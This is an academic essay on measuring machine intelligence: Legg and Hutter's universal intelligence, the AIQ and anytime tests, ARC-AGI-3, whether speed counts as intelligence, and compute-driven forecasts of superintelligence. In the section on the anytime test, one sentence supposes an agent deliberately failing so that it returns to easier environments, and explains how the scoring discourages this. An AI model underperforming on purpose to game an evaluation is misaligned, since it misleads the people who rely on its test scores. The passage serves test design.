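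In each cycle, the test puts the agent's latest and earlier actions on the input tape and runs the program. The first number the program writes is the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. A program that copies an action to its output therefore rewards the agent for choosing the action with the highest number. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance. They also used the first bit of each program to set whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero. Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine later used the same method.

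Many random programs make useless environments. Legg and Veness delete code that cancels itself out, such as a step right followed by a step left, and discard programs that have no read instruction or no write instruction. They also discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, whether it is slow or would never stop. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. The limit penalises slow environments more crudely than the speed prior does, because it removes programs that exceed 1,000 steps but doesn't reduce the weight of slower programs within the limit. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on the results.

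Υ's cap on total reward was impractical, since nobody can tell in general whether a program will stay within it. Discounting would give the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness therefore use runs of a fixed length in which every cycle counts equally.

The test included six agents. Random picks its actions at random. Freq ignores observations and usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) use versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. Q(λ) is more general than Q(0), and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

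Each agent was tested on 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which took too much computation to run that many times. With rewards between −100 and 100, a simple random sample of that size has a standard error of at most 1 point. Legg and Veness reduced the error by sampling more heavily where scores varied most and by running each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed.

In runs of 100,000 cycles, Random scored zero, and Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI scored progressively higher, in the order Legg and Veness had expected. Shorter runs lowered the learning agents' scores but did not change their order, except that MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its model seems to learn slowly but eventually become the most powerful.

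When Legg and Veness let MC-AIXI simulate more futures before each action, its AIQ score consistently rose. Giving it a longer history to learn from stopped helping at a depth of about eight, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. The extra simulations take more computation, which AIQ does not charge for, so a designer can raise an agent's score by buying a faster computer, as long as the agent uses it to plan more.

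Nearly 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, but programs with 20 or more carried a significant share of the weight. Legg and Veness looked through a variety of environments and found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible. These results partly answer the objection to Υ that a few short, trivial programs dominate the score, at least for this machine.

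They also changed the number of tape symbols to 2, 10 and 20, and swapped the order of reward and observation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. They found this encouraging, but considered it only one data point on the problem of choosing a reference machine, since every variant was still a form of BF.

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of possible observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the number of actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. The differences between agents were small, which may mean that the environments are not complex enough.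 Agents with many adjustable settings need a long search for their best configuration, so a thorough evaluation takes a lot of computation, even though the score does not include that computation.

Later work applied AIQ to newer learning algorithms. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, which use neural networks. All three reached a similar maximum score with enough training, but their scores differed widely when training was short. The deep methods started lower, and one of them, proximal policy optimisation, learned faster than the other. An AIQ score should therefore be reported with the length of the run, because the ranking of agents may depend on it. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský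 and Dvorák, 2025) tested a neural-network version of Q-learning. Pereyda (2025) also uses the abbreviation AIQ, but for an "Artificial Intelligence Quotient" that takes account of how complex and how dissimilar the tested domains are.

### A test that can stop at any moment

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) aimed to design one test for people, animals and machines, at any speed and any level of intelligence. They called it an anytime test because it should give a rough score if stopped early and a more accurate one if it runs longer.

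Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that sampling environments by simplicity would waste most of the testing time. By their estimate, the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. Many environments are also useless for testing, such as one that always gives the same reward. They therefore admit only environments in which the agent can always affect its future rewards. A wrong move may be irreversible, as long as the agent's later actions still affect its rewards. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero in the long run.

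To rank the environments, they adapt Levin complexity:

Ktmax(μ) = min { length of p + log₂ (longest response time of p) }

where p ranges over the programs that produce the environment μ, and the response time is the number of steps p takes to answer an action. A 20-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30. Counting the slowest response instead of the total time penalises environments that would keep the agent waiting. The definition considers only a fixed number of cycles, which makes it computable.

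The test begins with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond. In each round it selects an unused environment near the current level and lets the agent act until time runs out. If R is the agent's average reward, the two settings then change as follows:

new level = level × (1 + R/2)

new time limit = time limit × 1.5

An agent that earns 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10, and one that earns −0.5 drops to level 6. The final score is the plain average of the rewards from all rounds. An agent might try to fail on purpose to return to easy environments, but a large drop in level requires a large negative reward, which counts in the average.

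The time limit penalises slow agents. A person who needs one second for each action scores zero in the first 35 rounds, which take about three seconds altogether, because the limit stays below one second. The first 50 rounds take about 21 minutes. If the person averages 0.5 in the last 15 of them, the final score is 0.15, whereas a program fast enough to average 0.5 from the start scores 0.5.

As Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note, speed matters less the longer the test runs, but its influence fades very slowly because each round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. A test of 70 rounds would last about 49 days, and half of its rounds would still be too short for the person. A tester who knows something about the agent can start with a longer time limit, but scores from different starting points are harder to compare.

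In a real-time test, averaging the rewards instead of adding them up stops hyperactive agents from winning on speed alone. But an agent could then cheat by acting once at random and stopping if the reward was good, which would keep its average high. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count only part of an agent's record if it stops early. An agent that takes ten actions in the first 6 seconds of a minute and then rests has used a tenth of the time, so only a tenth of its actions count, which is the first one. All ten would count if it spread them over the whole minute.

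They also define a version that sets a number of interactions instead of a time limit. An agent that does badly in the timed version and well in the untimed one is intelligent but slow. The two scores together are more informative than either alone, although testing a very slow agent without a time limit could take a long time.

Schaul and colleagues instead propose splitting the agent's time into a learning phase, whose rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase, and letting the agent decide when to switch. An agent that needs thousands of practice runs can then compete with one that reasons from the start. They would also prefer the environment to keep running while the agent thinks, so that a minute of thought that is harmless in a slow game would be disastrous in a fast one.

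### People against a simple learning algorithm

A universal test should place people and machines on one scale. The C-test, from 1998, asked people to continue letter sequences of known complexity. For example, a, a, z, c, y, e, x interleaves a series running backwards from a with another that skips every second letter, so the next letter is g. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) reports that people's results correlated highly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But other researchers soon showed that fairly simple programs could also do well on IQ questions.

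Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues then gave an interactive test to 20 people and to Q-learning in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). The people were university doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff, aged 20 to 50. Each played seven games on boards of three to nine cells, with randomly generated connections between the cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the board in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The players saw the whole board as coloured squares with neutral symbols, and had to work out which character was which.

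Each game allowed between 20 and 80 moves, for a total of 350, which the designers expected to take about 20 minutes. Q-learning played the same games. The games were a simplified prototype of the anytime test. They didn't adapt their difficulty to the player, and neither thinking time nor computation affected the score.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the 20 people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51), nor was the effect of the number of cells. The sample was too small to show that the two were equal, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from an advantage of about 0.09 for Q-learning to one of about 0.05 for people, so any human lead on these games was small.

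Q-learning and people both did worse when the patterns were more complex, as measured by how far a file compressor could shorten them. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. One possible reason for the difference is that people carried experience over from one game to the next, while the algorithm started afresh each time.

The test did rank algorithms sensibly in a companion experiment. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo ran four agents for 10,000 steps on an eight-cell board (*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, 2011). An agent that moved at random averaged about 0, one that followed Good whenever it was in an adjacent cell about 0.5, and Q-learning about 0.63. An "oracle" that could foresee Good's next move reached about 0.83. Across many boards, Q-learning scored lower as complexity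 rose, while the other three agents' scores hardly changed.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. Some of the simplifications favoured the algorithm. They had tried 400 combinations of its settings on games of this kind and used the best, and the boards were small enough for the algorithm to store an estimate for every situation. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so social skill was useless, and what someone learned in one game was of little help in the next. Legg and Veness suspected that the randomly generated patterns suited algorithms better than people.

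Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered weighting environments by simplicity the more serious problem, because it favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction unlikely, even in environments with a long description. They wanted to give more weight to environments that reward accumulated knowledge and social ability. This would bring the test closer to the ordinary idea of intelligence but give up some of Υ's neutrality.

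The result counts less against Υ than against the hope that Υ matches ordinary judgements. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether some learning algorithms might equal or beat people by their measure. Someone who accepts the measure could accept the tie too, at least for environments this simple. Rejecting the tie means using a prior judgement about which agent is more intelligent to correct the weights.

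### Counting actions: ARC-AGI-3

The current benchmark ARC-AGI-3 penalises the use of a different resource. It belongs to a series that Chollet began and consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of its environments when the ARC Prize Foundation presented it in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*).

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a baseline from people who were new to the game:

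level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Matching the baseline earns 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. The rule divides by a resource, experience of the game, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system could reason for an hour before each move and get the same score as one that made the same moves immediately.

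A model's score also depends on its setup, the software between the model and the game. The setup presents each observation, determines which earlier moves remain available to the model, and converts its answers into actions. A model that loses track of what it has already tried will repeat experiments, which greatly lowers its score because the ratio is squared. Under that rule, a score of about 70% could mean that a system used 19% more actions than the baseline on every level, or that it matched the baseline on most levels and failed the rest.

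An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore measures a model together with its setup, just as bounded optimality evaluates a program together with the machine that runs it. A fair comparison of two models has to specify the setup each one used.

ARC Prize publishes the cost of running a system next to its score, and gives a cost per task for the earlier ARC tests. The cost does not affect the score, so two systems that both reach 80% tie even if one costs a hundred times as much to run. This amounts to reporting points on a curve of performance against resources, without setting how much to deduct from the score for computation.

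### What the tests keep of Υ

The tests differ on breadth, on the extra weight for simple environments, and on both possible charges for resources:

| | Range of environments | Extra weight for simple ones | Charge on the environment's computation | Charge on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Υ | all computable ones | yes | none | missed rewards while learning |
| AIQ | random BF programs | yes, through sampling | cutoff at 1,000 steps per cycle | missed rewards while learning |
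| Anytime test, timed version | any suitable class, up to all a computer can generate | starts simple, then adapts to the agent | logarithm of the slowest response | clock time |
| Comparison with people | seven small boards | shorter patterns more likely | none | missed rewards within a fixed number of moves |
| ARC-AGI-3 | games designed by people | no, later levels count more | none | number of actions |

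AIQ stays closest to the original definition. ARC-AGI-3 gives up the most breadth, and it reverses the definition's preference for simple environments by giving the later levels of a game more weight than the introductory ones. This weighting suits a test meant to separate strong systems, since easy environments do little to distinguish them. But its games are not drawn by any sampling rule from the set of all computable environments, so a score of 100% is not an estimate of Υ.

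Only the timed anytime test makes an agent's score depend directly on how many seconds it spends thinking, so the same program would score higher on a faster computer. Counting operations instead of seconds would remove that advantage, but this would be hard to do for people because nobody knows how to count a brain's operations in the same units.

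## Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

A program that makes the same choices on a faster computer can score higher in the timed anytime test, but its Υ stays the same. This difference matters in arguments about superintelligence, since computers can run far faster than brains. If speed counts as intelligence, anyone with a machine that thinks as well as a person could make it superhuman by buying faster hardware.

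### Two kinds of explosion

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguishes this from a speed explosion, which Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose it takes two years of design work to double the speed of computers, and computers that think as well as people take over that work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

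Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent. Machines could become faster without having any idea a person could not have had, or become more intelligent at a constant speed. He also considers a case in which each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which would take just under four years, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

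Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks speed and intelligence could still rise far beyond human levels. A speed explosion requires every part of the design cycle to accelerate. If a new chip factory takes a year to build however fast the designers think, each doubling of speed takes at least a year, and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of the argument by Yudkowsky, who later marked his essay as obsolete.

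Chalmers assumes for his argument that an increase in speed "with no other relevant changes" is not an increase in intelligence. Bostrom, by contrast, defines superintelligence so that greater speed alone can qualify. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions of three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The paper proposes restricting an AI's memory and clock speed for safety, but notes that a machine limited to human speed could still be a quality superintelligence.

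### What the extra compute speeds up

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) replies to Chalmers by asking what extra compute would be used for. He imagines a society of software agents, the insiders, who live in a simulated world while ordinary people watch from outside. Extra compute could speed up the agents, their environment or both, or add more agents.

The cases differ in how many observations an agent can make per decision. If an agent takes ten seconds to decide and its environment produces one new observation a second, it can make ten observations per decision.

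If the agent and the environment both run ten times as fast, the agent still has ten observations per decision. It makes the same choices as before, only sooner, and can't detect the change without an outside clock. Agents inside the environment who could observe the physical world would see people there slow down, but those people would not seem any less intelligent. If compute grew fast enough, the agents would live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time, and the outside world would appear to stop.

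People outside would see the insiders speed up. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall steadily further behind. Hutter suspects that the insiders' society might eventually look like noise, because an efficient society compresses its information and fully compressed data are indistinguishable from random data. He concludes that a speed explosion could happen without anyone, inside or outside, observing an intelligence explosion.

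Chalmers answers in a later paper, *The Singularity: A Reply*, that insiders would probably notice the speed-up. Some processes in their world are likely to keep their old speed, which would give them a comparison, and better algorithms would bring changes in quality as well as pace. Chalmers is questioning whether any real speed-up would be uniform, but this doesn't affect Hutter's claim about what would happen if one were.

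If the environment alone runs ten times as fast, the agent has 100 observations per decision. Hutter compares this to having very slow colleagues who suddenly start answering promptly. The agent can make better-informed decisions if it has enough compute to process the observations. If it can take in only 30 in ten seconds, it misses the other 70. It also makes only one decision for every 100 events, instead of one for every ten. Each decision may therefore be better, while the agent's control over events declines.

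If the agent runs ten times as fast but its environment does not, it still gets one observation per decision but can do ten times as much thinking about each event. Hutter expects this to produce better decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what an agent can work out from a given amount of information. In the Two Coins Game, for example, nobody can establish from three tosses whether the coins are slightly biased, however long they think.

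Running an unchanged program faster can even make it perform worse. Suppose a program turns up a shower's hot tap, waits ten seconds for warmer water to arrive, and turns the tap up again if the water is still cold. At ten times the speed, it would wait only one second each time, so it would turn the tap up ten times before the first change reached the shower head, and scald the person underneath. It would fail because its rule was suited to one ratio between its speed and the environment's.

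*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence. In its example, adapted from the writer Vernor Vinge, a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Hutter similarly observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. The dog is a good counterexample to the claim that speed is always enough, but it is less informative about a machine that can already reason about chess, because that machine may be able to use the extra time.

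Finally, extra compute can run more agents at the old speed. Each one still has ten observations per decision and notices no change in its abilities. Hutter argues that the limit on each agent's compute bounds its intelligence, even if its algorithms improve. The society may produce more inventions per year, and it might count as a more intelligent "super-organism", as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

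Whether adding more agents helps probably depends on how easy it is to check an answer. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, a thousand agents have a 99.996% chance that at least one succeeds. They can recognise a correct proof or password at once, but if the problem is to find a good economic policy, they still have to work out which of their thousand proposals to choose.

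### Two programs that make the same choices

Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both give the same output for every input. Υ gives them equal scores, because Legg and Hutter let the environment wait for each action.

The answer changes when the environment has a deadline. Suppose the coins in the Two Coins Game settle after one second, and a late guess wins nothing. Two programs always guess one head, but one takes 0.1 seconds and the other takes 3. With a total prize of 1, the fast program has a value of 0.5 and the slow one has a value of 0. The programs still compute the same function, but they no longer behave identically, because only the fast one guesses before the coins settle.

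Extra speed helps only if it lets a program meet another deadline. A program that takes 0.01 seconds does no better in this game than the one that takes 0.1. If there were four equally weighted versions of the game, with deadlines of 0.05, 0.5, 5 and 50 seconds, the 3-second program would meet two deadlines and average 0.25. The 0.1-second program would meet three and average 0.375. The 0.01-second program would meet all four and average 0.5, so making it faster would add nothing.

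*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (Gavane, 2014) defines a general measure that assumes the environment can change at any step of the agent's execution, so the agent's computation affects its score without a separate penalty. Gavane shows that some agents come arbitrarily close to the maximum score, and that an agent's intelligence depends on its capacity for parallel processing. Under this measure, the answer to Hutter's question is that two programs that compute the same function can differ in intelligence, and so can two machines that run the same program with different numbers of processors.

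Reinforcement learning research draws the same distinction. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts the conventional scheme, in which the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, with one in which the two advance together, so the action takes effect in a situation that has already changed. A piece from the Montreal research institute Mila, also titled *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of robots making an omelette, which burns if they are too slow.

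Parallel processing can solve part of this problem. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that start several computations at staggered times. If a model needs one second to choose a move and a game requires ten moves a second, ten copies that start a tenth of a second apart can supply every move. But each move responds to the state of the game one second earlier. The extra processors let the system act more often but don't shorten its reaction time, so they would help more in steering a ship than in catching a ball.

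In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested what happens when only the environment's speed changes. They built 100 small computer games in which objects keep moving while the player thinks, such as a keyboard whose keys rotate in space. At a high reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth of that speed, and 75% when each game paused until the model acted. At a low setting, it passed 8% at normal speed and 58% with pauses, so the extra reasoning raised its pass rate by 17 percentage points with pauses but by only one at normal speed.

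A slow agent can win a contest that pauses while it thinks and lose the same contest in real time. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a model that took about 19 seconds per response beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games paused for it. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) warns that paused tests could rank a slow, careful agent above a faster one that would do better in real time, and recommends reporting the losses from delay and from poor decisions separately. Υ resembles the paused tests because its environments wait for the agent to act.

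### A ceiling on intelligence

If intelligence has a maximum, an agent that reaches it can improve only by becoming faster or better informed. Hutter begins with a world that consists entirely of tic-tac-toe. A simple program can learn a perfect strategy by playing against itself. Once it has, running it a million times faster would not improve its play, so this world could have a speed explosion but not an intelligence explosion.

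Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer can carry it out in practice. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Chess programs can therefore keep improving without reaching perfect play.

AIXI has the highest possible score on the Υ scale, and real agents can only approach it. At face value, this makes an intelligence explosion impossible, because a score that can't exceed 1 can't grow without limit.

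Hutter shows that this conclusion depends on the scale. Let I be the intelligence of a chess program, with 1 for perfect play, and suppose that I rises steadily until it reaches 1 at a certain date. Nothing about this looks explosive. But we could also measure the program's intelligence as 1/(1 − I):

| I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Both scales rank all programs in the same order, yet the rescaled number goes to infinity as the date approaches. (For Υ, one would have to subtract from AIXI's score instead of from 1. AIXI scores slightly below 1, so 1/(1 − Υ) stays finite.)

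Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to I seems to make a program only a tiny bit more intelligent, whatever its starting value. That is reasonable for chess, but the rescaled number can also have a natural meaning. If I is the share of days on which a control system avoids an accident, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of days until an accident. Increasing I from 0.99 to 0.999 then reduces accidents from one in 100 days to one in 1,000, which is a large improvement in safety.

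Rescaling can also make an explosion disappear. If a measure of intelligence doubles with every generation of machines, its base-two logarithm rises by only 1 each time. Chalmers recognises this problem and restricts his argument to measures that match our intuitive judgements of intelligence. He also restates it in terms of particular capacities rather than intelligence. For example, if better programmers can create even better ones, programming ability might grow rapidly and bring other abilities with it.

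Specific achievements are a safer basis for comparison than rates of growth. A machine either can or cannot design a working vaccine in a week, whichever scale we use to measure intelligence. People arguing about superintelligence can avoid much of the difficulty by stating which tasks lie between human ability and the ceiling, instead of claiming that intelligence will multiply by some factor.

Hutter adds that a tiny difference in Υ might decide which agent survives or gains power. He compares this to races won by a split second, but admits that the comparison is weak. A better example is a long match: an agent that wins 51% of its games against another will win a match of 10,001 games about 98% of the time. Two agents with nearly the same Υ can also differ greatly in one complicated environment, and a higher Υ doesn't guarantee victory in any particular contest.

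How much a ceiling matters also depends on how close people already are to it. Hutter considers whether humans are nearly optimal at achieving their goals. If so, even machines with enormous compute would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so, and people could follow what the machines were doing by watching a recording in slow motion. He doubts that humans are so close to optimal but can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit. Nobody has calculated a human's Υ, so neither view is based on a measurement.

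Chalmers considers diminishing returns a more serious obstacle than the ceiling. If one generation of machines gains 10% in intelligence, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. But he argues that even a limited gain, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### Programs that make good use of time

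The argument that speed is separate from intelligence works best for a program that computes a fixed function. Many AI programs instead use anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever someone stops them and usually give a better one if they run for longer. On a faster computer, such a program can choose a different action before the same deadline. It then has a different policy, which may have a higher Υ.

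Suppose a chess program examines every continuation, and each position allows about 30 moves. At 900 times the speed, it can look two moves further ahead in the same time, one for each side. It may then detect a trap it would otherwise have missed. For a player who always guesses one head in the Two Coins Game, the same speedup only produces the guess sooner.

Hutter notes that the benefit of more compute depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms reach the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, usually of search or planning, if they have unlimited compute. In more realistic problems that require learning, algorithms usually stop improving before they reach the best answer. AIXI is the exception, since with infinite compute it could make the best decision in any situation, given what it had observed. Hutter therefore concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary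 between speed and intelligence".

Chalmers agrees that a faster mind is more intelligent. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Even if its algorithms were no better than ours, he would place it as far above us as we are above dogs. A single mind would have to run about 158 million times as fast as a person to fit five years of thought into a second. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and carry out experiments, which faster thinking would not speed up. If these took one year of the five, no increase in the speed of thought could make the project more than five times as fast. Chalmers's being would therefore also need a faster environment, or a way to replace experiments with calculation.

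Chalmers suggests distinguishing improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, and then simply stipulating which of them count as increases in intelligence. This is a sensible way to keep a debate clear, but it can be impossible to say how much of a gain came from each. The two mail-sorting programs from Russell and Subramanian's work show why. The careful one reads more addresses correctly, but on the original machine it misses every short deadline:

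| | Original machine | Machine ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick program | 90% | 90% |
| Careful program | 49.5% | 99% |

Suppose an engineer replaces the original machine and the quick program with the faster machine and the careful program, which raises the result from 90% to 99%. If she changes the machine first, the hardware adds nothing and the software adds 9 percentage points. If she changes the program first, the software lowers the result by 40.5 points and the hardware then raises it by 49.5. Both accounts are correct, and neither order is more natural.

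Definitions of superintelligence often include speed, even when their authors accept Υ as a scale of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would do so in less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that superintelligence probably has to involve a time limit, because a system that outperforms humans at every intellectual activity must also beat them at bullet chess. Players in bullet chess have a few minutes or less for the whole game, so AIXI would run out of time and lose every game.

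## How compute turns into capability in arguments about superintelligence

Forecasts of superintelligence often start from the growth of computing power, because chips are easier to count than abilities. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky objects to equating computing power with ability. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra about judging programmers' work by the number of lines of code. Dijkstra thought people should count these as "lines spent", and that counting them as lines produced put them "on the wrong side of the ledger".

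Compute, the number of operations available or used, is likewise a resource that a system consumes. Suppose two laboratories train models that do equally well on every test, but one uses ten times as much compute as the other. If compute counted as intelligence, the wasteful laboratory would have the more intelligent model.

A laboratory with twice as much compute will probably build a better model. To predict how much better, we need to know how much results improve with a given increase in compute, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about this.

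### Three quantities with similar names

The input and the output are especially easy to confuse when discussing "optimisation power", because writers use the phrase for both. Yudkowsky uses it for a result, measured in bits, while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses it for the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving a system. Forecasters also speak of "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms.

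| Quantity | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | how unlikely chance was to do as well | bits |
| Bostrom's optimization power | design effort spent on improving a system | none specified |
| Effective compute | computation, adjusted for better algorithms | operations |

Bostrom's quantity is part of a formula for how fast a system improves:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

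Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement to the system takes. If a team supplies 10 units of effort a year and each step takes 2 units, the system improves by 5 steps a year. At first the effort comes from people, but once the system can help design its successor, its own intelligence adds to the effort. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.

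The following argument conflates all three quantities: effective compute will grow a thousandfold in three years, so optimisation power will too; intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, so machines will improve a thousand times as fast.

The second step fails in both senses of "optimisation power". In Yudkowsky's sense, a thousandfold increase in compute adds only about 10 bits to a blind search, while a better method might gain far more. In Bostrom's sense, the increase depends on how the laboratory uses the compute. If people still do all the design work and the laboratory uses the new chips only to serve more customers, the design effort does not change. Even if the effort did grow a thousandfold, the conclusion would follow only if recalcitrance stayed the same. If each improvement also took a thousand times as much effort, progress would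 be no faster.

### What compute buys directly

Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence depend on compute to different degrees. Anyone who had a program that thinks like a person could create a speed superintelligence by running it on faster hardware. A collective superintelligence needs enough hardware to run its many minds and a way to organise them. But no amount of extra hardware will turn an existing program into a quality superintelligence if the program cannot use it. Extra compute can then contribute only indirectly, by helping researchers search for a better program.

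Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. This makes the differences between them less important in the long run. They still matter for forecasts, because a company can add copies of a system in a day, while nobody knows how long it takes to invent a better way of thinking.

Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that increase with compute. Such minds can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in working memory. They can also move to a better computer, make exact copies of themselves, and share what they have learned at high bandwidth. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company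 that already had an AI researcher could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking compute from other work.

Each copy of a human-level system would be no more intelligent than the original. But Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to a superintelligence. This is plausible for work that divides into many independent parts. They acknowledge that it is an open question how well so many similar systems would cooperate on a single problem.

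### How fast effective compute is growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends:

- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year.
- Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- More efficient algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Another decade of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the compute cost of a fixed workload to fall at least fourfold each year. At fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This forecast doesn't cover which new kinds of work would become possible.

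The algorithmic factor is the least certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. With the other two trends unchanged, effective compute would grow about 180 times in three years at the lowest estimate and about 53,000 times at the highest. One of the simpler benchmarks is the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By 2026, better algorithms had cut that time by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year.

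A single growth factor is also accurate only if a better algorithm is equivalent to the same multiple of compute on every task, which is often false. Suppose a chess program has 30 possible moves in every position. Examining all sequences of six moves means evaluating 729 million positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot change the choice of move, and in the best case it evaluates only about 54,000. Using it is then equivalent to having 13,500 times as much compute for sequences of six moves, and about 360 million times as much for sequences of 12. Effective compute is therefore well defined only for a stated task and level of performance.

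### Does compute or better software do most of the work?

The best evidence that compute matters comes from scaling laws, regularities in how models improve as developers train them with more resources. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in compute reduced a language model's prediction error by about 11%, over many orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues regard such laws as highly predictive over a limited range, although some have broken down. However, these laws describe prediction error rather than abilities, and they do not specify which abilities will appear at a given level of error.

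The AI researcher Richard Sutton drew a similar conclusion from the field's history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more compute eventually did better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they are given.

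Genewein and colleagues accept that more compute allows more search, but they say brute-force search fails in chess and virtually every other domain except toy problems. They attribute breakthroughs to more efficient search. For example, a program can learn which moves are promising, or estimate a position's value without playing the game to its end.

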